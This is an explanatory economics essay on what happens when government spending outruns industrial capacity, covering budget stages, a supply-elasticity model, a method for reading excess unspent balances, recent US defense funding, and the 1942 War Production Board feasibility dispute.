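# When government money outruns what industry can supply: rapid spending ramps and a crash AI program

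## What it means for money to outrun real resources

Absorptive capacity is the most spending that an industry, or a whole economy, can turn into extra real output in a given period. A legislature can multiply a program's funds with one vote, but a shipyard needs years to add a building dock, and a trainee welder needs years to become skilled. The United States reached this limit in 1942, when war orders exceeded what its factories could make, and again in the defense buildup of 1950–1952. The problem is worst for a crash program, a state project that accepts high cost to reach a goal sooner, whether the goal is a Moon landing or a large stock of computing power for artificial intelligence.

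Judging whether a program has outrun its suppliers requires distinguishing the money a government has promised from the goods actually produced. Several stages lie between the two, and each has a name in budget law.

### From a vote to a ship

According to the White House's *Budget Concepts* (2026), a chapter of the president's budget, the US Congress votes budget authority, which is legal permission to commit public money. It does not vote directly on how much agencies spend in a year. An agency uses budget authority to take on an obligation, a binding commitment to pay. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) gives the example of the Defense Department signing a contract for equipment. An outlay occurs when the agency pays.

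Suppose a navy wants one supply ship (the figures are invented). In October, at the start of the fiscal year, the legislature grants $1,000 million, enough for the whole ship. In March the navy signs a $900 million contract with a shipyard. It keeps the other $100 million for the radar, which it orders in the third year. It pays as the work proceeds.

| End of fiscal year | Obligations so far ($m) | Outlays so far ($m) | Unexpended balance ($m) | Ships delivered |
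|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 90 | 910 | 0 |
| 2 | 900 | 360 | 640 | 0 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 760 | 240 | 0 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 1 |

A dollar that helps pay for the ship's engine is budget authority in October of the first year and part of an obligation by March. It becomes an outlay in the third year, when the engine reaches the yard, but the navy can't use the engine until the ship is delivered at the end of the fourth. The ship's lead time, from order to delivery, is three and a half years.

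The unexpended balance in the table is authority that the navy has not yet paid out. The Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2005), which audits federal spending for Congress, defines it in its budget glossary as the sum of the obligated and unobligated balances. At the end of the first year, these are the $810 million under contract and the $100 million still free. This is normal. According to the White House, Congress grants the full estimated cost of most large procurement and construction projects at the start, and the payments stretch over later years. The navy's first-year outlay rate, the share of new authority that it pays out in the same year, is 9 percent. The White House expects a rate of 78 percent for the federal government as a whole in 2027, because benefits such as Social Security are mostly paid in the year that the authority for them arises.

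In a variant of the first step, a legislature can grant contract authority, which GAO lists among the basic forms of budget authority. The navy could then sign contracts in March, before the legislature had appropriated the cash, which it would have to do later.

The timing of government payments is also a poor guide to the timing of production. Briganti and Sellemi (2023), in *Why Does GDP Move Before Government Spending?*, found that US defense contractors start work and build up inventories when they win a contract, but the spending appears in the accounts two or three quarters later, when the government pays on delivery. Hickman (1955), in *The Korean Expansion*, described the same lag in the early 1950s. Outlays can therefore lag output, and they would lead it under a contract that pays in advance.

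### Where the excess goes

Suppose the legislature now approves $4 billion for four ships in one year, but the country's only suitable yard has two building docks. Three things can happen to the money for the third and fourth ships.

Money that outruns real resources may stay unspent. The navy signs contracts for two ships and holds $2,000 million unobligated. Often it cannot hold the money for long, because funds expire if an agency does not obligate them within a set period, typically one or several years according to the CBO. The navy could avoid that by signing four contracts at once. Its obligations would then look healthy, but the last two ships would have to wait until there was capacity to build them.

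The money may raise prices. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found that federal research spending raised scientists' pay, especially in defense-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Because salaries make up most research spending, he estimated that conventional estimates of how well such spending works may be 30 to 50 percent too high.

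Displacement happens when the program takes resources from other users instead of drawing on new output. For example, a shipyard postpones a ferry and moves its welders to a navy hull. Hickman records that in the Korean War buildup, the government's allocation of materials held back private investment outside defense after mid-1951. Displacement is different from a squeeze inside the budget. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) warns that higher defense spending risks crowding out social spending, but that loss may come from a decision about funds, and it could happen even with half the country's factories idle.

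These outcomes usually occur together. Goolsbee, for instance, found that salaries also rose at private firms without federal contracts, and he concluded that public money directly crowded out some private research.

### A one-market model

A small model gives a sense of the proportions. Let *P* be the price of a good and *Q* the quantity that suppliers deliver, both set to 1 before the ramp. Supply follows

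*Q* = *P*^*e*

where *e* is the supply elasticity, the percentage rise in output that follows a one percent rise in price. Total spending *S* is price times quantity, so *S* = *P* × *P*^*e* = *P*^(1+*e*). If spending rises by a factor *s*, then

- price rises by the factor *s*^(1/(1+*e*)), and
- quantity rises by the factor *s*^(*e*/(1+*e*)).

If spending doubles and *e* is 0.25, buyers pay 74 percent more per unit (2^0.8 = 1.74) and get 15 percent more units (2^0.2 = 1.15). Of every extra $100, about $15 buys additional goods at the old price, and about $85 goes into higher prices on everything suppliers deliver. To double output along the same curve, buyers would have to spend 32 times the original amount.

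The result holds for one market with no rationing, so that anyone who pays the going price gets the good, and with a supply curve that doesn't shift. Governments in a hurry often ration, by capping prices or deciding who is served first, and the excess money then produces a queue. The supply curve shifts if suppliers build new plant. "Spending" here means spending by all buyers in the market, and the government may be only one of them.

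Suppose the government buys half the output and doubles its spending, while private buyers spend the same number of dollars as before. Total spending rises by half. With *e* still at 0.25, price rises 38 percent and total output 8.5 percent. If output was originally 100 units, the government's purchases rise from 50 to about 72, and private purchases fall from 50 to about 36. The spending looks quite successful from inside the program, but about 14 of the government's 22 extra units would otherwise have gone to private buyers, and only 8 or 9 are new output.

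### Why supply is stiff at first and loosens later

Expanding quickly costs more than expanding slowly, even when the end point is the same. Economists call the extra expense adjustment costs, which include disrupted work, rushed hiring, and equipment bought before anyone knows how to run it. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, assume that these costs grow more than in proportion to the size of the change, so that building five laboratories at once is likely to be more than five times as disruptive as building one. Many models assume that the costs grow with the square of the change. If building one laboratory in a year brings 1 unit of disruption, building five in a year brings 25, while building one a year for five years brings 5. On that assumption, doing the same expansion in half the time doubles the adjustment cost.

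The budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, grew from about $14 billion to $27 billion between 1998 and 2003. Funding rose 76 percent after adjusting for consumer prices, but 66 percent after adjusting for the prices of biomedical research. Research thus became about 6 percent more expensive relative to other goods (1.76 divided by 1.66). That is a modest increase for such a fast ramp, and much smaller than Goolsbee's account of scientists' pay might suggest. Part of the reason may be that laboratories could recruit abroad. The number of postdoctoral researchers grew quickly, and much of the growth came from foreign-born PhDs, about half of whom had trained outside the United States.

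The number of researchers grew, but Freeman and Van Reenen found it hard to see a clear rise in scientific output, though they concede that nobody knows what would have happened without the doubling. The number of senior scientists running laboratories barely changed, so the young recruits had few independent posts to move into. When the budget stopped growing after 2003, laboratories came under pressure to cut staff, which should also be counted among the ramp's harms.

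The capacity of existing plants is another limit. *Convex Supply Curves* (Boehm and Pandalai-Nayar, 2020) models firms that must choose their maximum scale before they know what demand will be. Below that scale, a firm meets extra demand by producing more at a steady markup over cost. At its maximum, it cannot produce more, so it raises its price. As demand rises, more of an industry's firms reach their maximum, and the industry's supply curve steepens. Boehm and Pandalai-Nayar argue that capacity utilization (actual output divided by the output that plants could sustain) is enough to tell how steep the curve is at a given moment.

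Boehm and Pandalai-Nayar tested whether supply curves steepen near full capacity, using data on 21 US manufacturing industries from 1972 to 2011. To separate changes in demand from other causes of price and output changes, they used growth in foreign markets, purchases by large customer industries, and exchange-rate movements. After a demand shock, industries close to capacity raised their prices six times as much as industries far below it, and expanded output half as much. The supply curve was close to flat at low utilization. The supply elasticity was about 3.3 at median utilization and between 1.6 and 2.2 near full capacity. The version they published in 2022 keeps the finding that supply curves steepen.

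Put into the formula, these elasticities give the following results for a doubling of spending.

| Supply elasticity | Rise in price | Rise in output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (output cannot change) | 100% | 0% |
| 0.25 (the worked case) | 74% | 15% |
| 1 | 41% | 41% |
| 1.6 to 2.2 (manufacturing near full capacity) | 24–30% | 54–61% |
| 3.3 (manufacturing at median utilization) | 17% | 70% |

The two lower rows are probably too optimistic as a guide to a crash program. They come from ordinary year-to-year changes in broad industries, which are far smaller than a doubling. Since the curve steepens as output grows, an elasticity measured before a ramp overstates how much output the later dollars will bring. The estimates also hold the cost of labor, materials and energy constant, and a large ramp would push those costs up. When Boehm and Pandalai-Nayar dropped that control, the elasticity at average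 utilization fell from about 3.8 to about 1.4, with much wider error bands. They also tried to use defense spending as a source of demand shocks, but the statistical link was too weak to give usable results. So there is good evidence that the curve steepens, but little on how steep it gets during a military or other state ramp. An elasticity of 0.25 is well below anything they measured. It suits a narrow market with a few suppliers, all busy, such as the yard with two docks.

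These limits ease over time. Within months a supplier can add overtime and a second shift. Within a few years it can train people and build plants, which lets it supply more at the same price. In the same manufacturing data, an industry whose capacity had grown by an extra one percent charged about 0.2 percent less for the same output. The supply of skilled people can also grow. Where scientists are scarce, Freeman and Van Reenen expect more money to raise wages at first and to draw more talented people into science later.

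### Money ceilings and supply ceilings

The Hungarian economist János Kornai gave the classic account of this problem while trying to explain the chronic shortages of socialist economies. In *Resource-Constrained Versus Demand-Constrained Systems*, Kornai (1979) wrote that a firm trying to produce more can be limited by its physical resources, the demand for its goods, or its own budget, and he characterized systems by which of these limits is in effect. He added that when the state almost automatically covers a firm's losses, the firm's demand for inputs becomes almost insatiable. Contractors in a crash program may come close to that position as long as somebody else pays for the overruns.

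A single program is under a money ceiling when more funding would let it deliver more. It is under a supply ceiling when real resources are the limit, so more money would bring higher prices, delay or displacement but no more output. Which ceiling applies depends on what one more dollar would bring, and by when.

The model gives a number for the first half of the question. On a curve with elasticity *e*, one more dollar of spending brings *e*/(1+*e*) dollars' worth of extra output at the going price. With an elasticity of 3.3 that is 77 cents, and with 0.25 it is 20 cents. Few real programs are at either extreme, and "money ceiling" and "supply ceiling" are best read as the two ends of that scale. A program manager who counts only the program's own deliveries will place it too close to the money end, because goods taken from other buyers look the same on arrival as new ones. A government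 may well want to take goods from other buyers, in a war for example, but it should know that part of its spending does this.

Whether money or industrial capacity is the limit can depend on the deadline. If the navy has funds for one ship and the yard has two docks, the limit is money, and another $1,000 million brings another ship in about three and a half years. Once both docks are full, if the navy insists on that date, the same sum pays for some overtime and higher wages for welders. If it can wait ten years, the money might pay for a third dock, and the limit is money again. The money also has to go to the input that is in short supply. If engines are scarce and welders are plentiful, spending more on welders doesn't help, while spending the same amount on a second engine supplier could bring the delivery date forward.

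## Measuring the gap in budget records

A large unexpended balance is, on its own, weak evidence that a program has more money than it can use. The navy that ordered one supply ship still had $910 million unpaid a year after the vote, even though its ship was on schedule. An analyst has to work out how large the balance would be if every supplier delivered on time, and then look only at the excess.

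### The procedure

1. Put budget authority, obligations, outlays and deliveries for the program in one table, with a row for each fiscal year, and add each column up over time. Count deliveries in units, because dollar figures also rise when prices do.
2. Find the normal payout pattern, meaning the share of a year's authority that the agency pays out in the same year, in the next year, and so on. The best source is the program's own record from before the ramp. Similar programs are the next best.
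3. Apply that pattern to the authority the legislature has granted. This gives the outlays to expect. Authority minus expected outlays is the normal balance.
4. Subtract the normal balance from the actual one. Only the excess can be a sign of limited absorption.

Let *A*ₛ be the authority granted in year *s*, and let *F*ₖ be the share of a year's authority that the agency has normally paid by the end of the *k*th year after the grant. The normal balance at the end of year *t* is the sum of *A*ₛ × (1 − *F*ₜ₋ₛ) over all years *s* up to *t*.

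Suppose an army buys radars at $10 million each (the figures are invented). Before the ramp, it paid out 10 percent of each year's authority in the same year, 30 percent in the second year, 40 percent in the third and 20 percent in the fourth. Radars normally arrive in the second year after the grant. The legislature now votes $1 billion, then $2 billion, then $4 billion in each of the next three years. The table gives running totals, with money in millions of dollars and radars in units.

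| End of year | Authority | Obligations | Outlays | Unexpended balance | Normal balance | Excess | Radars due | Radars delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 900 | 900 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3,000 | 2,800 | 550 | 2,450 | 2,400 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 7,000 | 6,600 | 1,550 | 5,450 | 5,000 | 450 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 11,000 | 10,600 | 3,050 | 7,950 | 6,400 | 1,550 | 300 | 230 |
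| 5 | 15,000 | 14,600 | 4,800 | 10,200 | 6,800 | 3,400 | 700 | 380 |

In year 5, the army would normally still have $3,600 million unpaid from that year's $4,000 million (90 percent), $2,400 million from the previous year's (60 percent) and $800 million from the year before that (20 percent). The normal balance is therefore $6,800 million.

The problem is in the deliveries. The factories produced 100 radars in year 3, 130 in year 4 and 150 in year 5, when 400 were due. They seem to be approaching a limit not far above 150 a year, and the last two rounds of funding mostly lengthened the queue. The obligations don't show this, since the army has committed 97 percent of its money. Counting the full $10.2 billion as money the army couldn't use would overstate the problem threefold.

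The payout pattern is the weak point of the method. If the army had normally paid 10, 20, 35 and 35 percent over the four years, the excess in year 5 would be $2,400 million instead of $3,400 million. Using the most recent pattern can hide the gap, because overloaded suppliers deliver later and the agency then pays later. Using a pattern from quiet years counts the time needed to build a new factory as a failure to absorb money, even if everyone planned for it. It is safer to calculate the excess with both patterns and report the range.

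The balance can also be misleadingly small. A government that pays its contractors in advance may have spent almost all its money before receiving any radars, and only the delivery columns would show that.

### Why money stays unspent

Subtracting the normal balance removes the effect of ordinary lead time. Any remaining excess can come from slow government, overloaded industry, or a need that has gone away, and each tends to show up differently in the records.

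| Cause | Money not yet obligated | Obligated money not yet paid | Deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lead time | Normal | Normal | On schedule |
| Late appropriation or slow contracting | Above normal | Normal or low | Late, while suppliers wait for orders |
| Industry unable to deliver | Near normal | Above normal | Late, while suppliers are full |
| The need has vanished | Above normal, often after cancellations | Falling | No longer wanted |

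In the radar program, only $400 million of the balance is not under contract, so slow contracting can't explain a $3,400 million excess. If the army had signed contracts for only half its money, the analyst would have to check whether the factories were full before blaming them. More money wouldn't help in either case, but an agency can speed up its contracting within weeks, while expanding a factory takes years.

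At the end of the Second World War, the United States had a very large unspent balance because the need for the money had vanished. In September 1945, Truman (1945) asked Congress to cancel $28.7 billion of the Army's money, since a smaller Army would need fewer supplies. For the Navy, he had already proposed cancelling $8.3 billion in appropriations, $3.2 billion in contract authority and $5.3 billion in balances left from earlier years.

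Congress passed a bill that December, but Truman withheld his approval because a rider would have broken up the national employment service within 100 days and handed it to the states. He did not object to the cuts and, according to his statement, published by the Truman Library (1945), ordered the budget director to put the money in a reserve that agencies could not spend. Congress then passed the cuts again without the rider in the *First Supplemental Surplus Appropriation Rescission Act, 1946* (1946), and added more in the *Second Supplemental Surplus Appropriation Rescission Act, 1946* (1946).

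| Appropriations cancelled ($ billion) | February 1946 | May 1946 |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian agencies | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| Army, including its air forces | 30.3 | 1.6 |
| Navy | 14.4 | 3.0 |
| Total | 47.6 | 6.4 |

Congress also withdrew contract authority, including $1.25 billion for the Navy's public works and $600 million for lend-lease, the program of aid to allies. Cancellations before June 1946 totaled $53.9 billion in appropriations and $4.7 billion in contract authority, according to a White House release summarized in the published edition of Truman (1946). The president asked for another $3.1 billion in cancellations. By January 1947, five rounds of cuts had reduced the authorized program by more than $64 billion, according to the Truman Library (1947).

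Most of this money is weak evidence of what American industry could make. The first act took back $11.8 billion from the Army's air forces and $8.1 billion from its ordnance account, but also $1.8 billion for soldiers' food and $1.6 billion for clothing and equipment. By August 1946, the armed forces had shrunk from a peak of 12.3 million people to 2.7 million (Truman Library, 1946). Congress also barred the Navy from starting new ships, apart from five advanced warships and seventeen small craft. Some of the balances from earlier years may have been money that contractors were unable to use during the war, but the acts list sums by account, not by cause, so nobody can separate that part using these records.

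### The 2025 reconciliation money

The Pentagon's recent spending shows how a high obligation rate can mislead. In July 2025 the One Big Beautiful Bill Act gave it $152.4 billion on top of its regular budget. On October 28, 2026, the Department of War, formerly the Defense Department, announced that it had obligated $148.5 billion of that money by the end of fiscal 2026. Newsroom America's *Department of War Obligates 97.5% of $152.4 Billion OBBBA Funding* (2026) reproduces the figures, which the department calls an early estimate. The Navy and the Air Force each obligated 99.2 percent of their shares, the Army 98.1 percent, and the remaining offices 94.9 percent. The department says it deliberately held back part of the money for three investment offices until fiscal 2027.

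The announcement covers only obligations, so there is no public figure for outlays or deliveries, the two columns that matter most. Other facts about the money suggest that both would be far below 97 percent.

One factor is the calendar. Senators complained in July 2026 that the Defense Department had yet to commit more than $75 billion, according to Roll Call's *DOD spent record fiscal 2026 funds at breakneck pace in final weeks* (2026). Roll Call estimates that the department then obligated about $60 billion in roughly ten weeks. A contract signed in September 2026 with a two-year lead time delivers its first item in September 2028, however quickly officials signed it.

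The law also allows slow payment. Federal Budget IQ's *OBBBA Implementation and Implications* notes that agencies may obligate the money until fiscal 2029 and that outlays can run until fiscal 2034. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hurst*, one Pentagon technology office received $500 million that it cannot use until fiscal 2027 and plans to spend into fiscal 2029.

Some of the money that moves fast buys no equipment. Federal News Network's *DoD plans to spend entire $152 billion from reconciliation bill* (2026) describes a spending plan with nearly $2.9 billion for troops' housing allowances, most of it as a one-time payment. An agency can obligate and pay that money within weeks, but the speed doesn't show how much missile plants or shipyards can supply.

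The department had a reason to hurry, because a 1985 deficit-control law would automatically cut 8.3 percent from defense money of this kind that was still unobligated on October 1. On $75 billion, that would have meant a loss of about $6.2 billion. The rush therefore reflects a deadline as well as readiness to buy, but it also suggests that the July backlog came largely from slow government, because a shortage of factory capacity would not have disappeared in ten weeks. A Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) transcript is consistent with this, as a speaker at a July hearing acknowledged "problematic delays in apportionment and decision making" through the end of 2025. (Apportionment is the step in which the White House budget office releases money to an agency.) Now that the money is obligated, any shortage of supplier capacity will appear over the next few years as unpaid obligations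 and late deliveries. Munitions output will be one indicator to watch.

Officials' and reporters' wording adds to the confusion. In March 2026 the Pentagon's acting finance chief said that the department had allocated all but $1.3 billion of the money, or about 99 percent (Defense One, *Record-smashing $1.5-trillion spending proposal will fund only the ‘most essential things’*, 2026). Four months later, roughly half the money was still not under contract. Allocating money means deciding what it is for, a step that comes before obligating it. Roll Call uses "spent" and "obligated" for the same sums. Some lawmakers also count a total of $156 billion, while the department counts $152.4 billion. Two percentages are comparable only if they use the same term and the same total.

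Germany's special defense fund has a similar gap between contracts and payments. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, parliament amended the constitution to let the government borrow €100 billion for the armed forces outside its normal debt limit. By the end of 2023 the government had signed contracts for more than half of it but paid out less than a tenth. Much of the difference was ordinary lead time. The 35 F-35 fighters it ordered in December 2022, for example, were not due to start arriving until 2026. In 2025 parliament exempted most defense spending above 1 percent of GDP from the debt limit. That removed much of the legal limit on defense spending, so German payments and deliveries since then should be a better test of industrial capacity than those from the fund's early years.

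### The fiscal 2027 request

In the United States, the limit set by funding may now be loosening. The administration asked Congress for $1.5 trillion for national defense in fiscal 2027, an increase of 42 percent. More than $750 billion would go to developing and buying weapons and equipment, up from less than $400 billion in recent years, according to the Department of War's *Honorable Jay Hurst and Lt. Gen. Steven Whitney Hold Press Briefing*. About $1.15 trillion of the request was for the regular budget, and the other $350 billion depended on another reconciliation bill.

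That bill is in trouble. The House Republicans' plan contained only $60 billion for defense, according to Defense Daily's *House Republicans’ Blueprint For Reconciliation 3.0 Includes $60 Billion For Defense*. The Senate Appropriations Committee wrote a regular defense bill of nearly $1.1 trillion, and MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the committee moved nearly $69 billion of the reconciliation request into it. In mid-October Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth still insisted on the full $1.5 trillion. By the end of the month, defense officials were working on a plan closer to $1.1 trillion, according to a Politico report summarized in *Pentagon Lowers Its Sights on $1.5 Trillion Budget Request* (Rainey 2026). The $1.5 trillion request was a 42 percent increase, which implies a fiscal 2026 total of about $1.06 trillion, so the smaller plan would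 be only slightly larger than the fiscal 2026 budget.

A smaller budget might delay few 2027 deliveries of weapons whose makers already have full order books. The effect on drones is harder to judge. Hegseth counts about $50 billion for autonomous and robotic systems in the reconciliation request, against $1.2 billion in the 2025 law, according to Defense Daily's *Hegseth Pushes For Reconciliation With At Least $350 Billion For Defense* (2026). If Congress refuses this roughly fortyfold increase, drone makers will probably be short of money at first, but with the full amount they could well reach a supply ceiling before spending it all.

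The request also includes $113.1 billion to expand the defense industrial base and $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk, and both deserve separate treatment. The industrial base money would buy future capacity more than present output, so cutting it could reduce how much industry can supply years later.

Money that arrives late in the year leaves less time to sign contracts. Congress has funded the government only until December 11, 2026, under a stopgap law, and Defense Daily reports that the White House asked for exemptions in the next stopgap so it could raise munitions purchases. Next year's table may therefore show an excess balance caused by late funding, even as factories wait for orders.

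### When does a buildup begin?

Economists who study the effects of military spending face a similar problem, because they must decide which date to assign to each dollar of spending. Briganti and Sellemi found that payment lags production, so the payment date is often too late.

In her 2011 article *Identifying Government Spending Shocks*, Valerie Ramey used *Business Week* and other periodicals to estimate how much people expected defense spending to change, and dated each change to when the news appeared. She found that forecasters and the press had often anticipated the spending changes that standard statistical methods treated as surprises. Those methods suggested that government spending raises consumption and real wages, but with the earlier dates, both tended to fall. Ramey estimated that each extra dollar of government spending raised GDP by between 60 cents and $1.20.

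Gillian Brunet instead uses budget authority, which dates defense spending to when Congress makes the funds available. She estimates that each dollar of spending raises GDP by more than a dollar, a larger effect than in many estimates based on recorded payments. Her measure is also more practical for tracking a spending ramp, because Congress votes publicly on an exact sum, whereas Ramey's measure requires a judgment about what people expected.

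The two measures would diverge on the fiscal 2027 request. A news measure would have to put some value on the $1.5 trillion proposal as soon as investors and contractors took it seriously, then revise that value as the reconciliation bill lost support, while an authority measure would record nothing until Congress voted. Authority can also overstate demand when a legislature later takes money back. Anyone who treats the wartime votes of 1942–1945 as purchases has to subtract the $54 billion that Congress cancelled in 1946, which paid for no goods. Neither measure counts deliveries, so a study that uses one to date a buildup still needs output data to measure how much the buildup produced.

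## Testing a program against national capacity: the United States in 1942

A government can tell from budget records that a program is overloaded only after deliveries have started to slip. To find out before signing contracts, it needs a feasibility test, which compares the program's physical requirements with what the economy can produce by the deadline. Economists at the War Production Board, which directed American industry during the Second World War, developed such a test in early 1942, when the armed forces were ordering far more than the country could make. The military did not cut its program until November.

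### Why the agencies could order too much

Congress voted almost $100 billion for the war in the six months after the United States entered it in December 1941, and another $60 billion in the next four months. The agencies that bought weapons and supplies placed more than $100 billion of contracts in the first half of 1942, on top of about $20 billion of earlier orders. The new contracts included $68 billion for munitions, $12.6 billion for industrial plant and $6.9 billion for military construction.

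Crum, Fennelly and Seltzer (1942), in *The National Product and Its Composition*, estimated total U.S. output in 1941 at about $113.5 billion in 1940 prices. The war orders therefore roughly equaled a year's national output, including civilian goods and services.

Congress no longer limited the pace of spending, because it now voted money in lump sums and the agencies had more than they could commit. At the end of February 1942 they had about $90 billion left to commit, according to the Civilian Production Administration's *Minutes of the Planning Committee of the War Production Board* (1946), the record of a small group of advisers with no operating duties. Fred Searls, a committee member who also worked for the Army's Ordnance Department, warned in March that procurement officers were under pressure to commit the money as early as possible.

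Half a dozen agencies bought separately, and nobody was adding up the total. They included the Army, the Navy's bureaus, the Maritime Commission, which built merchant ships, and the Treasury, which bought some of the supplies for allies. Donald Nelson, the chairman of the War Production Board, had the power to take over their purchasing but left it with them because he thought a new buying organization would slow production. *Coordinating the War Agencies*, a chapter of an official history of the war administration, compares agencies that act independently to many people writing checks on one bank account, which is soon overdrawn even though each check may be reasonable.

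Manufacturers signed military contracts because the prices were generous and they expected to get materials. The contracts carried priority ratings, which the government used to make suppliers fill some orders before others. Some manufacturers signed when their plants were already full, hoping to expand.

The programs then began to take resources from one another. Merchant ships took steel from the Navy, and the Navy took aluminum from aircraft. Locomotive plants switched to tanks when the railroads needed locomotives more. By the summer of 1942, competition for components had shut down scores of production lines. Parts of the war program were displacing one another, and no agency could see this from its own orders alone.

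The goals grew along with the contracts. In December 1941 officials expected about $35 billion of munitions and war construction in 1942. The figure was $47 billion on February 20, $52 billion on February 26 and $62.6 billion in mid-March.

### The method, step by step

The economist Robert Nathan chaired the Planning Committee. Simon Kuznets, who led its research and later won a Nobel prize in economics, did much of the analysis with Stacy May, the board's director of statistics. They treated the country as a single producer and estimated how much of its output could go to the war.

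The test starts with a forecast of total output. A paper that the committee considered in February 1942 put national income at $105–110 billion for 1942 and about $125 billion for 1943. Nathan explained that he was using national income to measure production, the upper limit on what the country could make for soldiers and civilians together. Gross national product, which Kuznets used in his own study, is a better measure here because the prices of military goods include business taxes and depreciation, and national income leaves these out. According to Crum and colleagues, gross product was $97.1 billion in 1940 and national income was $77.3 billion, so a planner who used national income would have understated the size of the economy by about a fifth.

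The forecast depends mainly on how many more people can go to work. Crum and colleagues, who made a separate forecast in 1942, show the arithmetic:

- They counted about 4 million unemployed in January 1942 and expected the armed forces to absorb the same number.
- Additional workers would have to come from other groups, mostly women at home and young people in school. They estimated that about 3 million would join by the end of 1943.
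- Between 1938 and 1941, each extra million workers had brought about $5 billion of extra output. Three million more would add $15 billion to the 1941 total, making about $128 billion.
- They lowered this to $125 billion because of wartime friction, and thought $130 billion possible with longer hours and new plants for steel, rubber and aluminum.

The second step subtracts what the country cannot give up. According to a Hoover Institution review of Jim Lacey's *Keep From All Thoughtful Men*, a history of the dispute, Kuznets allowed for civilian consumption and investment and for the cost of distributing goods. Where he had to make assumptions, he usually chose ones that left more for the military. The February paper's estimate was $40 billion for munitions and war construction in 1942 and $60 billion in 1943, plus $7 billion and $10 billion for soldiers' pay and food. At those levels, the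 war would take about 44 percent of national income in 1942 and 56 percent in 1943.

Both sides of the comparison must also use the same prices. The $40 billion and $60 billion were in 1941 prices. If prices rose 20 percent, the value of the same output would go from $125 billion to $150 billion, and the ceiling would seem to have risen. The military side was also hard to price. The services had sometimes estimated unit costs above what they were paying, which inflated their objectives. May noted that the government was paying more for a worker's output in a munitions plant than buyers had ever paid for that worker's output of civilian goods, so a forecast built on civilian prices might be too low.

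The economists could then compare the ceiling with the objectives. The table uses the February forecast and the objectives the committee had by March 17.

| $ billion | 1942 | 1943 |
|---|---|---|
| National income | 105–110 | about 125 |
| Feasible munitions and war construction | 40 | 60 |
| Military pay and food | 7 | 10 |
| Left for all other uses | 58–63 | 55 |
| Stated objectives for munitions and construction | 62.6 | 110.1 |
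| Excess over the feasible level | 22.6 (57%) | 50.1 (84%) |

Meeting the 1943 objectives in full would have left about $5 billion for all other uses. Consumers alone had bought $66 billion of goods and services in 1940.

The committee also looked at monthly rates, because an annual total doesn't show whether spending can rise fast enough during the year. With pay included, the stated program for 1942 came to $75 billion, or $6.25 billion a month. Actual spending at the start of the year was $2.5 billion a month. To make up for the slow start, the monthly rate would have had to reach about $10 billion by December, which Nathan considered far out of reach. May and Kuznets expected $4 billion a month by June and thought roughly $6 billion possible by the end of the year. May then multiplied the December rate by twelve to get a 1943 target of $72 billion, pay included. Edward Dickinson, the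 committee's executive director, objected that this allowed for no growth during 1943.

The last step was to check individual materials. Searls had argued in February that a program might take a reasonable share of national income and still fail for lack of particular materials, tools or plants. Nathan agreed that dollars were an imperfect measure but pointed out that tanks, ships and barracks have no other common unit. The committee assessed the program in dollars and also asked Kuznets for supply and demand studies of more than a dozen materials.

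According to the Hoover Institution review, Kuznets found definite shortages for 1942 in rubber, nickel, TNT and smokeless powder, and probable ones in aluminum, vanadium, wool and toluol. He thought the 1943 program was impossible because there would be too little copper, zinc, nickel, rubber and ammonium nitrate, and he expected acute shortages of steel and aluminum once essential civilian uses were counted. Some kinds of machine tools would take more than two years to supply in the numbers required for 1942.

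Toluene, the raw material for TNT, shows how such a check works. In September 1941 the Army wanted 2.8 million pounds of TNT a day, and by March 1942 some estimates had reached 10 million. Making that much would take about 250 million gallons of toluene a year, and other uses brought the total to 300 million. The country was producing 60 million, and an Army officer told the committee to expect about 175 million by early 1943. Nearly all the growth had to come from oil refineries, which make toluene alongside gasoline. Those refineries were now having trouble shipping their gasoline to the East Coast, and they could not keep running without a way to dispose of it. A shortage of gasoline transport could therefore limit the output of explosives, and a calculation of national income would not have revealed this.

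Searls estimated that industry could meet only 65 percent of the ammunition objective. It followed that the government should build no more ammunition plants and should release the materials set aside for them to the rest of the program.

### Eight months of argument

On March 17, 1942, Nathan and May told Nelson that the objectives looked wholly impossible and should come down to $40 billion for 1942 and $60 billion for 1943. They attached a list of proposed cuts that would bring 1942 to $42.6 billion. The list kept planes and merchant ships at their full amounts, but cut Army ordnance from $15.6 billion to $9.2 billion and construction other than factories from $8.4 billion to $4.0 billion. They called the list arbitrary and did not defend it, but thought a concrete schedule would speed up agreement.

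They expected an oversized program to leave the country with plants it had no materials to run, half-finished goods it could not complete, and existing factories standing idle. The committee therefore wanted an immediate halt to contracts for new plants and tools, except those Nelson approved.

Nelson took the problem to President Roosevelt and insisted that the services revise their own programs. This had little effect that spring and summer. In late August Kuznets presented a new analysis, concluding that the program was still too large and that no single organization was responsible for setting it. Each procurement agency set its own objectives without looking at the others' claims on the same resources. Nathan's committee wanted a high-ranking body that would weigh strategy, production and social needs together.

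Lieutenant General Brehon Somervell, who ran the Army's Services of Supply, agreed in his reply that production scheduling should improve but rejected nearly everything else. He thought the data were unreliable and the differences between Kuznets's estimates were too small to justify changing the goals wholesale. He preferred to trust the president, Nelson and officers who knew production over economists and statisticians who did not. He recommended that the report be "carefully hidden from the eyes of thoughtful men." Nathan told his colleagues on September 17 that Somervell had missed the importance of a feasible program, and sent Somervell a reply.

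Somervell's rudeness made the exchange famous, but his position was defensible. The estimates were uncertain, and revising the objectives meant recalculating the whole Army supply program in the middle of a war. A high target may also elicit more effort than a cautious one. The committee itself had accepted that argument for aircraft. In March it judged the president's goal of 60,000 planes for 1942 unattainable, but advised keeping it for psychological reasons because likely production was not far below it.

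The economists answered that a target slightly out of reach may motivate people, but one that exceeds capacity by half sends steel to plants that will never open. Their March memorandum asked for goals large enough to encourage an all-out effort but not so large that they disrupted the program. By October, Somervell was conceding that the 1942 objectives would probably be met three months late. Thomas Blaisdell, the third member of the committee, observed that scheduling production around that delay would mean admitting that the objectives were too high.

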